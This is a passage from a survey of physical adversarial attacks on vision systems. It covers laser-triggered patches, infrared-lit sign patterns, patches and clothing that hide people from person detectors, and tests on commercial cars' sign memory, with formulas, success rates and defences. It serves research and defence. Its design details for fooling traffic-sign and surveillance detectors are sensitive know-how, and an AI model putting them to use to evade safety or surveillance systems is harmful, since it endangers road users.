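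### A patch that a laser switches on

A printed patch affects every camera that passes, which makes it easy to discover. *L-HAWK* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents patches designed to stay harmless until someone points a laser at a particular car's camera.

The method relies on the rolling shutter used in most cameras with a CMOS sensor, which exposes the sensor row by row instead of all at once. A laser that flashes in time with the shutter reaches only some rows, leaving a coloured stripe in the picture. To find a patch that fools the detector only when the stripe is present, the search alternates between improving the patch and choosing the strength of the stripe.

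A real stripe is uneven because laser light scatters inside the lens. Liu and colleagues measured this by averaging several frames with the laser on and subtracting the average with it off, then used the difference in the search. In digital tests, optimising the patch alone gave an average success rate of 15.2%. Optimising the stripe as well raised it to 41.8%, and using measured stripes raised it to 94.4%. As with paint, much of the improvement came from a better model of what the camera records.

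They then tested four cameras in a parked car, with the laser 30 metres away and a separate design for each camera. Counting only tests with the laser on, the average success rates were 98% for a webcam, 95% for a dashcam, 85% for a depth camera and 72% for a phone. The same laser produced a brighter stripe on the phone. With the phone, the detectors almost always missed an object the attack was meant to hide, but the YOLOv3 detector reported a nonexistent object in only 23% of frames, compared with 97% with the dashcam.

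The paper's headline result is a 91.9% success rate at 50 metres, with the car moving at 5 km/h. The 50 metres is the distance from the laser to the car, while the patch was never more than 15 metres from the camera. The rate covers only attacks that hid or created an object, and counts only the most successful run of 50 consecutive frames from a video of about 300. Against the detector Faster R-CNN, the attack that creates an object scored 50% over the best 50 frames, 25% over the best 100 and 16.7% over the best 150. Each figure corresponds to 25 successful frames.

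A second test is easier to interpret because it counts every usable frame as the car approaches from 15 metres to 1 metre:

| Speed | Frames | Hides an object | Creates an object | Changes an object's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 150 | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 30 km/h | 50 | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 50 km/h | 25 | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of keeping the laser aimed at the camera. They also note that a green stripe removes the red from a stop sign, so the laser light itself may help hide the sign.

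The light in the main test was about 511 lux, a measure of the light falling on a surface. In a separate outdoor test, Liu and colleagues compared 2,237 lux in the day, 758 lux at dusk and 119 lux against the light. The average success rates across the three conditions were 98.7% for hiding an object, 62.1% for creating one and 50.4% for changing a label. Even the daytime test was dim compared with direct sunlight, which can reach about 100,000 lux.

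As a defence, Liu and colleagues suggest making cameras expose their rows in random order, which would scatter the stripe across the picture, or start each frame at a random row, which would move the stripe from frame to frame. Software that looks for adversarial patches found at least 99% of them while the laser was on but fewer than 5% while it was off, so they are hard to find before an attack begins. The software may also be too slow for a moving car.

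### Infrared light that people cannot see

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which has a slightly longer wavelength than visible red light. Many cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some manufacturers leave the filter out to improve night vision. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) attack cameras without the filter by shining an infrared lamp at a traffic sign through a film printed with small squares. The squares block the infrared light, so the camera records normal-coloured squares on a reddened sign, while a person sees an ordinary sign.

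They model the lit areas by adding a share of the sign's red value to each colour channel:

value with infrared = ordinary value + ρ × ordinary red value

The factor ρ is largest for the red channel. If ρ is 0.5 for red, a red value of 0.4 becomes 0.6. The lamp's power is fixed, so ρ falls as other light increases. If daylight becomes five times stronger and the camera reduces its exposure to match, ρ falls to about 0.1.

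The attacker needs only the classifier's probabilities, not its gradients. The search places squares at random, then moves some of them and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to the wrong answer. It moves fewer squares as it goes on. For the physical tests, Zimmer and colleagues also averaged over random views, motion blur and lightness changes of up to 20%.

They measured the effect of daylight in simulation, using German signs for the two classifier attacks and an international collection for the detector:

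| Light on the sign | Speed limit read as the lowest limit | Stop sign read as a speed limit | Sign hidden from YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lux | 96.1% | 76.4% | 100% |
| 2,000 lux | 92.5% | 69.2% | 100% |
| 3,000 lux | 81.4% | 57.2% | 99.2% |
| 4,000 lux | 41.1% | 15.1% | 95.4% |
| 5,000 lux | 4.7% | 1.3% | 84.5% |

The success rate of the targeted attacks on the classifier drops sharply between 3,000 and 5,000 lux, but hiding a sign from the detector still usually works. In a separate simulation at 10 lux, patterns made for one classifier caused a different classifier to give a wrong answer 56% to 77% of the time.

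The physical tests used real signs, with ten patterns for each kind of attack. In a basement at about 1,000 lux, every pattern worked from the standard camera position. In a car park with similar light, the success rate was 90% for lowering a speed limit, 80% for raising one and 100% for the other attacks. The infrared lamp caused no errors without a pattern, so the pattern was responsible. When a car drove past from 30 metres away, the attacks succeeded in 80% to 99% of frames at 10 km/h and in 84% to 98% at 30 km/h. Most tests used a hobbyist camera without an infrared filter. Nine of ten patterns also worked on a second camera, of a kind sold for driving systems.

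Zimmer and colleagues describe the attack as robust in bright conditions, but their outdoor evidence is for about 1,000 lux. For stronger daylight they have only their simulation, which predicts that the targeted attacks fail well below full sun. The attack is a more realistic concern at dusk, at night or in deep shade. Headlights made no significant difference in their tests, because European rules limit the light that headlights can cast on a sign 2 metres high to about 22 lux at 9 metres.

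A printed film shows only one pattern, but with a persistence-of-vision display an attacker can change the pattern or switch it on from a distance. The display moves a row of flashing lights so quickly that a camera records a complete picture. Researchers tested a near-infrared version in 2026 on two traffic signs with 12 models, at distances of up to 20 metres and in varying light, and reported high success rates.

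One software defence uses the extra edges that the squares create. Zimmer and colleagues used a program to divide each picture into separate shapes, then rejected any sign with too many shapes. This cut the attack's success to about 2% in still photos and 25.3% from a moving car, where the signs were often small. They chose the cut-off using the same photos they report results for, so the defence may do worse on new ones.

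An infrared-blocking filter is a more direct defence, because it stops the light before it reaches the sensor. According to Zimmer and colleagues, however, it worsens vision in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. A filter would also do nothing against a projector or a green laser, because it has to let through the visible light that the camera needs.

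## Patches and clothing that defeat object detectors

The patterns on the turtle and the stop sign each worked on one object, and people could still recognize that object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to notice. They designed a conspicuous printed sticker that an attacker can put next to almost any object to make a classifier output "toaster".

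### One sticker for any scene

The search pastes the patch p into a photograph x at a place l, after a transformation t that turns or resizes it. If A(p, x, l, t) is the resulting picture, the aim is to:

maximise the average of log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t)) over random x, l and t

This is expectation over transformation in which the photograph also varies. The pattern can't depend on a particular background, because the background changes at every step. The patch also replaces the pixels under it, so it needs no penalty for differing from them.

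Brown and colleagues designed one patch to fool five ImageNet classifiers at once. In a black-box version, they designed the patch using four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. They tried each patch size on 400 random photographs, placing the patch at random. To work reliably on an unknown classifier, the patch had to cover much more of the picture than an attack tailored to one image. Other researchers had changed a classifier's answer for most 32-by-32-pixel photographs by altering one pixel, or 0.1% of the picture. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, was far less effective than the patch.

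Brown and colleagues tested their patch as a printed sticker on a classifier called VGG16. The classifier labelled a table with a banana on it "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

"Adversarial Patch" explains how a printed patch can make a classifier label a photograph of a banana as a toaster. A photograph may contain several things but has only one correct label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent than any real object. If this explanation is right, a detector shown the same scene should find a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana. To hide an object from a detector, a patch has to be designed to suppress the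 detection of that object.

### Suppressing every box

To hide an object, a pattern has to suppress every box in which the detector could find it. The version of YOLOv2 in the stop-sign tests below proposes 1,805 boxes per image, five for each cell of a 19-by-19 grid.

Movement makes a detector harder to fool, because different cells become responsible for a sign as it shifts in the picture, and larger boxes replace smaller ones as a car approaches it.

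Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, dealt with this by adding up a penalty over all the boxes. Their detectors give each box a score that is positive if it seems to hold an object, and the loss is:

loss = sum of [max(score + 1, 0)]² over all boxes

Suppose three boxes score 2, 0.5 and −3. Their penalties are 9, 2.25 and 0, and the slopes of the penalty with respect to the score are 6, 3 and 0. The search therefore gives the most weight to lowering the score of the most confident box, less to the second, and none to the third, which the detector would discard anyway.

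### The argument over stop signs

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues published *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, for which they ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photos and videos of altered stop signs that had fooled classifiers. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photos and found the altered signs in the videos about as well as real ones. The researchers gave no frame counts and considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

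"Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs" (2017) attributes an earlier attack's success against a classifier to the way the experiment cropped its pictures. Cropping tightly around a sign and resizing the result to 32 by 32 pixels makes a distant sign look much like a near one and removes most of the effect of viewing angle. A detector has to find its own box, and the box rarely fits exactly, so the pattern appears at different positions and sizes inside it. The detector can also use the surroundings, which the crop removes.

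These are good reasons to expect a classifier attack to fail on a detector, but the test could not show that detectors are safe, because nobody had designed the signs to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this and claimed only that there was no evidence of a successful attack yet. In December they presented such evidence themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. However, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) object in *ShapeShifter* that the changes were very large and that the sign blended into its background so well that even people would have trouble seeing it.

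*ShapeShifter* attacks Faster R-CNN, a detector whose first stage proposes regions that might hold an object and whose second stage labels each region. Chen and colleagues averaged the loss for their chosen label over all the proposed regions. The step that discards overlapping regions has no useful gradient, so at each iteration they ran the first stage, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and calculated the gradient through the second stage alone. They randomly varied the stop sign's size, position and rotation, and changed only its red area so that people could still read the white letters.

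They printed three patterns, two with a target label and one without. Indoors, they took 15 photos of each from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and at angles of up to 60 degrees. Outdoors, they drove towards the signs at 5 to 15 miles an hour, starting about 200 feet (61 metres) away:

| Target label | Indoor photos without a correct detection | Video frames | Stop sign | Target | Nothing | Other |
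|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 93% | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 | 0 |
| Sports ball | 93% | 445 | 0 | 160 | 284 | 1 |
| None | 73% | 367 | 0 | not applicable | 361 | 6 |

An unaltered stop sign stood beside the altered one during the drives, and the detector recognised it in every frame, so distance and poor light can't explain the failures. A majority vote over frames, the safeguard that Lu and colleagues had proposed, would not have helped. Making the detector produce a particular wrong label was much harder, and worked in 47% of frames for "person" and 36% for "sports ball". The "sports ball" label was also partly correct, since that sign looks as though it has a ball painted on one corner.

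The patterns were much less reliable against other detectors. Chen and colleagues tested seven other models, trained on the same data, on their indoor photos. Six detected a stop sign in all 15 photos of the untargeted pattern, and the seventh detected one in 12. The "person" pattern worked better against these models, and three of them detected the sign in at most 4 of its 15 photos.

The group behind the original stickers replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018). They replaced the classifier's loss with the highest probability of "stop sign" in any YOLOv2 box, and minimized it. Their first patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the picture, so they placed and rotated the sign at random during the search. They also switched to a penalty on abrupt colour changes, which gave smoother patterns that worked from further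 away.

They filmed a full-sized poster and a real sign with two stickers, starting from 30 feet (9 metres). These are the shares of frames in which the detector missed the sign:

| Pattern | YOLOv2, indoors | YOLOv2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

The pattern was designed without using Faster R-CNN, so the results on that detector show real transfer indoors and much less outdoors. They probably overstate the attack's success, because the detector reported only objects with at least 80% confidence, whereas Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 30%. Eykholt and colleagues also don't report how often the detector missed an unaltered sign, so the pattern may not have caused all the misses.

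In a preliminary test, several copies of a sticker on a wall and a cupboard made YOLOv2 detect stop signs that did not exist. This happened in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video, from within 10 feet.

The two replies settled whether a printed pattern can fool a detector, but not whether an attacker would use one. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down. Signs also go missing without any attacker, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs regardless. This is a strong objection to the stop sign example, but it is weaker for a person who wants to walk past a security camera undetected. A bag over the head would attract attention, and a detector could still find the rest of the person's body.

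### A board that hides its holder

People are harder to hide than signs because they differ in build, clothing and pose. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 cm square, printed it on cardboard and held it in front of the body. Instead of one picture of the target, they used many photographs of pedestrians. They let YOLOv2 find the people, put the current patch at the centre of each, and then minimised:

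loss = α × L_nps + β × L_tv + L_obj

L_nps adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. L_tv is the total variation penalty used for the eyeglass frames. L_obj is the highest objectness score in the picture, which is YOLOv2's estimate of how likely a box is to hold an object of any kind. The constants α and β weight L_nps and L_tv.

Thys and colleagues tried two other versions of the last term. The table shows how many people YOLOv2 still found in digital tests at a threshold of 0.4:

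| Patch | People detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Designed to lower the "person" probability | 77.6% |
| Designed to lower objectness × "person" probability | 39.3% |
| Designed to lower objectness | 26.5% |

YOLOv2's own detections defined who counted as a person, so the 100% figure does not measure its accuracy. Patches designed to lower only the "person" probability worked little better than noise. The search tends to replace "person" with another label, and one of the product patches looked like a teddy bear, another class that YOLOv2 detects. Such a patch is less likely to work on a detector that was not trained to recognize teddy bears.

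Thys and colleagues write that their printed board "seems to work quite well" on camera, but they give no success rate. The holder had to keep it near the centre of the body, the position used in the search for the pattern. The pattern also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

### Modelling the folds in a T-shirt

Cardboard stays flat, while a shirt wrinkles with every step. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured these wrinkles by printing a checkerboard on a shirt and filming people walking in it. Software located the corners of the squares in each frame, up to 128 of them, and matched them between frames. A formula called a thin plate spline then filled in the movement of every point between the corners:

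shift = a₀ + a₁φ + a₂ψ + sum of cᵢ × U(rᵢ) over all corners i, with U(r) = r² log r

Here φ and ψ are the point's horizontal and vertical positions, and rᵢ is its distance from corner i. The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole pattern. The sum adds local bends, with the weights cᵢ fitted so that the corners move as they did on film. One such formula gives the horizontal shift, and another gives the vertical shift.

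During the search, the computer applied these warps to the pattern along with the usual changes in size, brightness and blur. The training films had 2,003 frames. Xu and colleagues also fitted a formula to 960 printed colour samples to predict how each colour would look on fabric.

They compared their shirt with two others. One was designed without the warp, and the other was printed with a version of the cardboard patch that they had retrained on their own films. In the digital tests, a frame counted as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found a person in ordinary clothes, which ruled out cases where the detector had stopped working.

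| Pattern | YOLOv2, digital | YOLOv2, printed | Faster R-CNN, digital | Faster R-CNN, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard patch on a shirt | 24% | 18% | 22% | 14% |
| Shirt designed without the warp | 48% | 37% | 34% | 26% |
| Shirt designed with the warp | 74% | 57% | 61% | 47% |

The cardboard patch had a 24% success rate in Xu and colleagues' test, but in the patch designers' own digital test, YOLOv2 missed 74% of people. Xu and colleagues used a higher confidence threshold, 0.7, which should have made it easier to hide people from the detector. The gap suggests that the result depends heavily on which pictures are used and on who prepares the competing method.

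The printed shirt worked in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. The rate fell to 32% when the wearer sat down, because sitting hides part of the pattern. Busy backgrounds mattered less. The shirt worked in 73% of frames in an office and 54% at a crossroads.

### The limits of a pattern on the chest

Xu and colleagues' shirt worked well up to 4 metres away and up to 20 degrees to one side. At 30 degrees, the success rate fell sharply, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly.

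The detector sees less detail in a pattern that is farther away. If the camera's view is 60 degrees wide and the software shrinks each frame to 416 pixels across, as in these tests, a 40 cm pattern is 36 pixels wide at 4 metres and 21 pixels wide at 7 metres.

A pattern looks narrower from an angle, so a flat 40 cm pattern looks 20 cm wide from 60 degrees to the side. On a body, part of the pattern also turns out of sight. If the chest were a cylinder 30 cm across, a 40 cm pattern wrapped round the front would have 11% of its width hidden at 30 degrees and 30% at 60 degrees. Raised arms and loose fabric can hide more.

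### Patterns made for other detectors

Xu and colleagues' shirt patterns rarely worked against a detector they were not designed for. In digital tests, the pattern for YOLOv2 and the one for Faster R-CNN each fooled the other detector only 10% to 13% of the time. A pattern designed against both, by averaging the two detectors' losses, succeeded 60% of the time against YOLOv2 and 32% against Faster R-CNN. Giving more weight to whichever detector was harder to fool changed these rates to 53% and 47%, which is better for someone who doesn't know which of the two a camera uses.

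Wu and colleagues found much stronger transfer. They designed patches on 10,000 photographs of people and measured average precision (AP):

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 81.6 | 82.2 |
| Plain grey | 48.0 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Made for YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 18.1 | 21.5 |
| Made for YOLOv3 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 31.5 |
| Made for Faster R-CNN | 22.6 | 40.2 | 23.5 |
| Made for all three | 13.4 | 29.8 | 24.2 |

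A grey rectangle lowered AP by 16 to 32 points just by covering part of the person, so it is a fairer baseline than no patch. The patch made for YOLOv2 worked about as well on the other two detectors as the patches made for them. The patch made for all three, which was designed using a retrained copy of Faster R-CNN, did worse than the YOLOv2 patch on every detector. Designing a patch against more models does not guarantee better transfer, perhaps because one pattern of limited size cannot work well against all of them.

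Much of this transfer disappeared when the patterns were printed. Wu and colleagues photographed people holding posters at 15 locations, and Faster R-CNN's performance fell only slightly. The poster for YOLOv2 worked poorly when held upside down, which shows that the particular pattern mattered, not just its colours and shapes. They then printed sweatshirts and photographed a wearer from the front and back at 10 locations. The YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not transfer well.

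To find out where the effect was lost, Wu and colleagues printed photographs of people and dressed the printed figures in paper patches, like paper dolls. This removed the folds of real clothing, yet the patches did only slightly better than the posters. They concluded that most of the loss happens in the camera, through coarse pixels, processing and compression.

Wu and colleagues also found that adding thin plate spline warps made their patterns less effective, which conflicts with Xu and colleagues' T-shirt results. They suspect that the warps made the search for a pattern too difficult. Xu and colleagues took their warps from films of real shirts, while Wu and colleagues simulated random crumpling, which may have optimized their patterns for folds that cloth seldom makes.

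The table below compares the attacks on person detection. The rates come from different thresholds and test pictures, so the only reasonably safe comparison is between digital and printed results within a row.

| Pattern | Detector | Distance and angle in physical tests | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardboard (2019) | YOLOv2 | Board aimed at the camera | 74% missed | No rate |
| T-shirt (2019) | YOLOv2 | Best within 4 m and 20° | 74% missed | 57% missed |
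| T-shirt (2019) | Faster R-CNN | No separate rates by distance or angle | 61% missed | 47% missed |
| Sweatshirt (2019) | YOLOv2 | Two distances, front and back | AP 63.6 → 10.7 | About 50% missed |

*3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), another attack on YOLOv2 with printed clothes, reports a success rate of 87% in digital tests. In physical tests, the rate was up to 100% for a person standing still and up to 77% for a moving person. The physical figures are best cases, so they do not show that the pattern worked better once printed.

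### Clothes that work from every side

Covering a shirt with copies of one patch may not solve the problem of viewing angle, because from most directions the camera sees parts of several copies and perhaps no complete one. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, therefore looked for a texture in which any large enough piece fools the detector.

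The researchers first trained a network to turn a grid of random numbers into a pattern. The network applies the same operations everywhere, so a larger grid gives a larger cloth with the same kind of pattern throughout. They then searched for the best small block of input numbers to repeat. If the block were a row of four numbers, ABCD, the cloth would be made from ABCDABCD, and a camera might capture the part made from CDA. The search therefore treats the block's opposite edges as joined, and tests pieces that cross the join as often as any others.

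Hu and colleagues made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people wearing them turned in a full circle 2 metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 test frames for each garment. The clothes significantly lowered the detectors' performance. The test included the side and back views that a chest patch leaves exposed, but not long distances.

The texture was also very conspicuous. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, imitated ordinary camouflage instead, which has a few colours in irregular blocks. They scattered control points over the fabric, each with a colour, and let nearby points decide the colour of each pixel:

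weight of a colour = sum of e^(−distance / α) over its control points

A colour's probability is its weight divided by the total weight of all colours. If a pixel is 1 cm from the only green point and 2 cm from the only brown one, green has a probability of 73% when α is 1 cm and 98% when α is 0.25 cm. These probabilities change smoothly as the points move, so the search can reshape the blocks.

Hu and colleagues then render a 3D person in a T-shirt and trousers under varying light, choosing a camera angle more often if the detector still finds the person from it. They also have to simulate folds. Clothes are sewn from flat pieces, so edges that join on the body, such as the left edge of the front and the right edge of the back, may be far apart on the printed sheet. Simply warping the sheet would drag colours from the back onto the sleeves. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate the warp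 on a second map that keeps adjoining parts of the garment together, and use the sheet's layout for printing.

Camouflage patterns designed to fool YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and the newer deformable DETR reportedly had high success rates on real clothes seen from several angles. People rated the camouflage as much more natural than earlier adversarial clothes and close to everyday clothes.

### Newer patterns and newer detectors

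Recent designs mostly address two weaknesses of patches, which work less well at a distance and against unknown detectors. The 2025 paper *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* builds a patch from clusters of pixels, which survive resizing better than single-pixel detail.

Adding detectors weakened the result of Wu and colleagues' combined patch. Liu, Wang and colleagues choose models by their gradients, which might avoid this problem when the target detector is unknown. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) addresses a third weakness by designing clothes for sequences of frames rather than only single pictures. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tests clothing against detectors with added defenses.

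In *AdvTiles* (August 2026), Wang, Long and colleagues built camouflage from small tiles, optimising both the tiles and their arrangement. They rendered the clothed person with Gaussian splatting, the technique also used to reconstruct cars from photographs. They reported an average success rate of 86.2% across several person detectors, higher than earlier attacks. They also had the clothes made and tested them at different distances and angles and against different backgrounds.

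Researchers can therefore still fool detectors in 2026 with patterns designed to do so. Most of the detailed rates above are for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, which date from 2017 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how well the old shirts would work now. The evidence is also weaker for newer detectors that the designer did not have. R-PGA's car camouflage, for example, had a much weaker effect on two larger models than on the one it was made for. An average such as Wang and colleagues' 86.2% could combine near-certain success on some detectors with much lower rates on others.

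## Tests on commercial cars, cameras and vision-language models

Researchers who report high success rates have usually chosen the detector, camera and viewpoints themselves. In a working system, the attacker faces an unfamiliar model, a changing scene, and software that combines many frames before it acts. Most printed patterns do much worse under these conditions, although two fooled one commercial car every time. Signs with written instructions, which target models that can read, have lost less of their effect when printed, but the tests so far have been small.

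### Patches drawn onto real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) is a test set of 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, it includes the settings needed to draw a patch realistically, matching the sign's angle and lighting, instead of pasting the patch flat onto the photograph.

Four points on the sign's outline determine how to tilt and stretch the patch. For the light, the computer applies a simple formula to every value in the patch:

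relit value = α × patch value + β

The method takes β and α from the real sign's pixel values. β is the 20th percentile, and α is the gap between the 20th and 80th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.15 and 0.55, β is 0.15 and α is 0.40. White in the patch then becomes 0.55 and black becomes 0.15, so the pattern keeps only 40% of its designed contrast. To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 real signs in four scenes, with and without a printed patch, and compared the printed patches with drawn ones.

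They then attacked three detectors with full knowledge of each. They made one patch for each kind of sign from five photographs, and the patch had to work on all the other signs of that kind. The table gives the share of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. The second column shows how much of a 36-inch (91 cm) stop sign each patch would cover.

| Patch | Share of stop sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
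|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 10 × 10 inches | 9% | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 19% | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 37% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The smallest patch raised the error rate by only 11 to 18 percentage points. Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less of a threat than people believed, because a patch large enough to work reliably would attract attention. But the largest patch is close in size to what Eykholt and colleagues used on their stop signs, and they designed their stickers to look like graffiti, so a passer-by could notice them without suspecting their purpose.

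The patches may also have been weaker than they could be, since Hingun and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might do better with more than five photographs. They used 50 in a simpler version of the test, which sorts the signs into 11 groups by shape and size. In that version, the smallest patch added 23 to 32 points according to their results table, although their text gives 8 to 12.

The simpler version also allowed a comparison with the usual laboratory shortcut of pasting a drawing of a sign onto random backgrounds. Among signs that the detectors had found without a patch, the smallest patch succeeded against 57% to 89% of the drawings and 28% to 39% of the real signs. For the largest patch, the gap shrank to between 13 and 18 percentage points. Results on the drawings also did not predict which kinds of real sign would be easiest to attack.

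Lighting accounted for much of the difference. When Hingun and colleagues left out the relighting formula, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points against YOLOF and 14 against Faster R-CNN. Using a cruder method to fit the patch to the sign's angle made less difference. A test that pastes in a patch at full contrast therefore overstates how well the patch would work on a real street, even if the angle is right.

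### One printed patch from many positions

Each photograph in that test set shows a sign from one position, so the set can't show how a patch performs as the camera moves. *AdvScene*, a study from May 2026, measured this with seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. The researchers designed a patch for each object to make an image classifier give a chosen wrong label. They printed the patches, attached them to the objects and photographed them from many positions.

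They compared the photographs with two kinds of simulation. One warps the flat patch to suit the camera angle and pastes it into the picture. The other uses Gaussian splatting to rebuild the scene from photographs and fixes the patch to the object's surface in three dimensions. These are the shares of views in which the classifier gave the chosen label:

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | Rebuilt scene |
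|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
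| All views | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Over all views, the flat overlay was wrong by 6 percentage points, because its errors partly cancelled. For close views from a steep angle, it predicted 59.9% when the true figure was almost zero. The rebuilt scene was much more accurate for those views, but it overestimated the patches' effect by 15 to 17 points beyond 3 metres. This error matters for road signs because a car's camera first captures them from much further away.

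Between 1 and 3 metres, the printed patches worked best at steep angles of 45 degrees or more. However, the table's rows may contain different mixtures of the seven objects, so the table is better evidence about the two simulations than about the effect of angle.

In driving scenes rebuilt from Waymo's public data, the researchers used patches to try to hide traffic signs from two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. They designed each patch from a single view, and its effect faded faster in one direction than in the other because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. The two detectors also failed from different positions, so a patch that fools both from the original view may fool only one a few metres further on.

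*AdvScene* also tested which design techniques help a patch work from new positions, this time on rebuilt scenes of everyday objects. Patches made without expectation over transformation (EOT), the averaging method used for the turtle, had almost no effect away from the original view. Random changes in angle, size and position produced most of the improvement, while random blur and noise alone produced almost none. Widening the range of changes helped up to a point, after which the gains became inconsistent.

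These results do not necessarily conflict with Hingun and colleagues' finding that light matters more than geometry. They compared ways of drawing a patch onto a sign whose position was fixed, while *AdvScene* moved the camera and did not study changes in light. An attacker has to cope with changes in both light and camera position.

### When one good frame is enough

A car approaching a sign records it in many frames. Suppose that a pattern hides the sign in 80% of them. The car would still miss the sign if it took a majority vote over recent frames, the safeguard that Lu and colleagues had proposed. But if the car remembers any sign it has detected once, the pattern has to work in every frame. With 30 independent frames, the chance of that is:

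0.8³⁰ = 0.0012, or 0.12%

Real frames are not independent, because two taken a moment apart show almost the same view in the same light. A pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, which raises the attacker's chance of fooling all 30. If the frames came in three groups of ten, and the pattern worked on either all or none of the frames in each group, that chance would be 0.8³, or 51%. If it worked on either all or none of the 30, the chance would be 80%.

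Uneven performance along the road has the opposite effect. Suppose the pattern works in all 15 distant frames but in only 60% of the 15 near ones. The average is still 80%, but if the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the sign in every frame falls to 0.6¹⁵, or about 0.05%.

A car's memory of detected signs helps an attacker who wants it to detect a sign that does not exist, because one detection is enough. A fake sign with a 10% chance of being detected in each frame has a 96% chance of being detected at least once in 30 independent frames. The chance is lower if the frames are correlated.

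Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that commercial cars do have this kind of memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had stood. In every trial, three of the four models they tested behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software usually drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

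To estimate what this does to an attack, Wang and colleagues divide the approach to the sign into stretches. Each stretch is the distance the car covers in t, the shortest time it needs to memorise a sign. To hide the sign, the attack has to succeed in every stretch:

chance of hiding the sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ, where m = d / (v × t)

Here f₁ is the share of frames in which the pattern works in the first stretch, f₂ the share in the second, and so on. The number of stretches, m, depends on the length of the approach, d, and the car's speed, v. Over 30 metres at 30 miles an hour, a t of one second gives 2.2 stretches, and a pattern that works in 80% of frames throughout has a 61% chance of hiding the sign. If a single frame at 20 frames per second were enough, there would be 45 stretches, and the chance would fall to about 0.005%.

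The answer therefore depends heavily on t, which Wang and colleagues could not measure exactly. The shortest display they tried, one second, always worked on the three cars with a memory, so the true value may be lower. To account for this, they averaged over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds.

They applied the formula to three published attacks: RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They used printed stop signs outdoors and the detector that each attack was designed for.

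| Attack | Average over all frames | Worst 5-metre range | Hidden for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hid the sign almost perfectly from more than 20 metres away but worked in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. The car would usually detect the sign at that closer range, so the formula counts the attack as a failure, but a driver warned only 10 metres before a junction may have too little time to stop.

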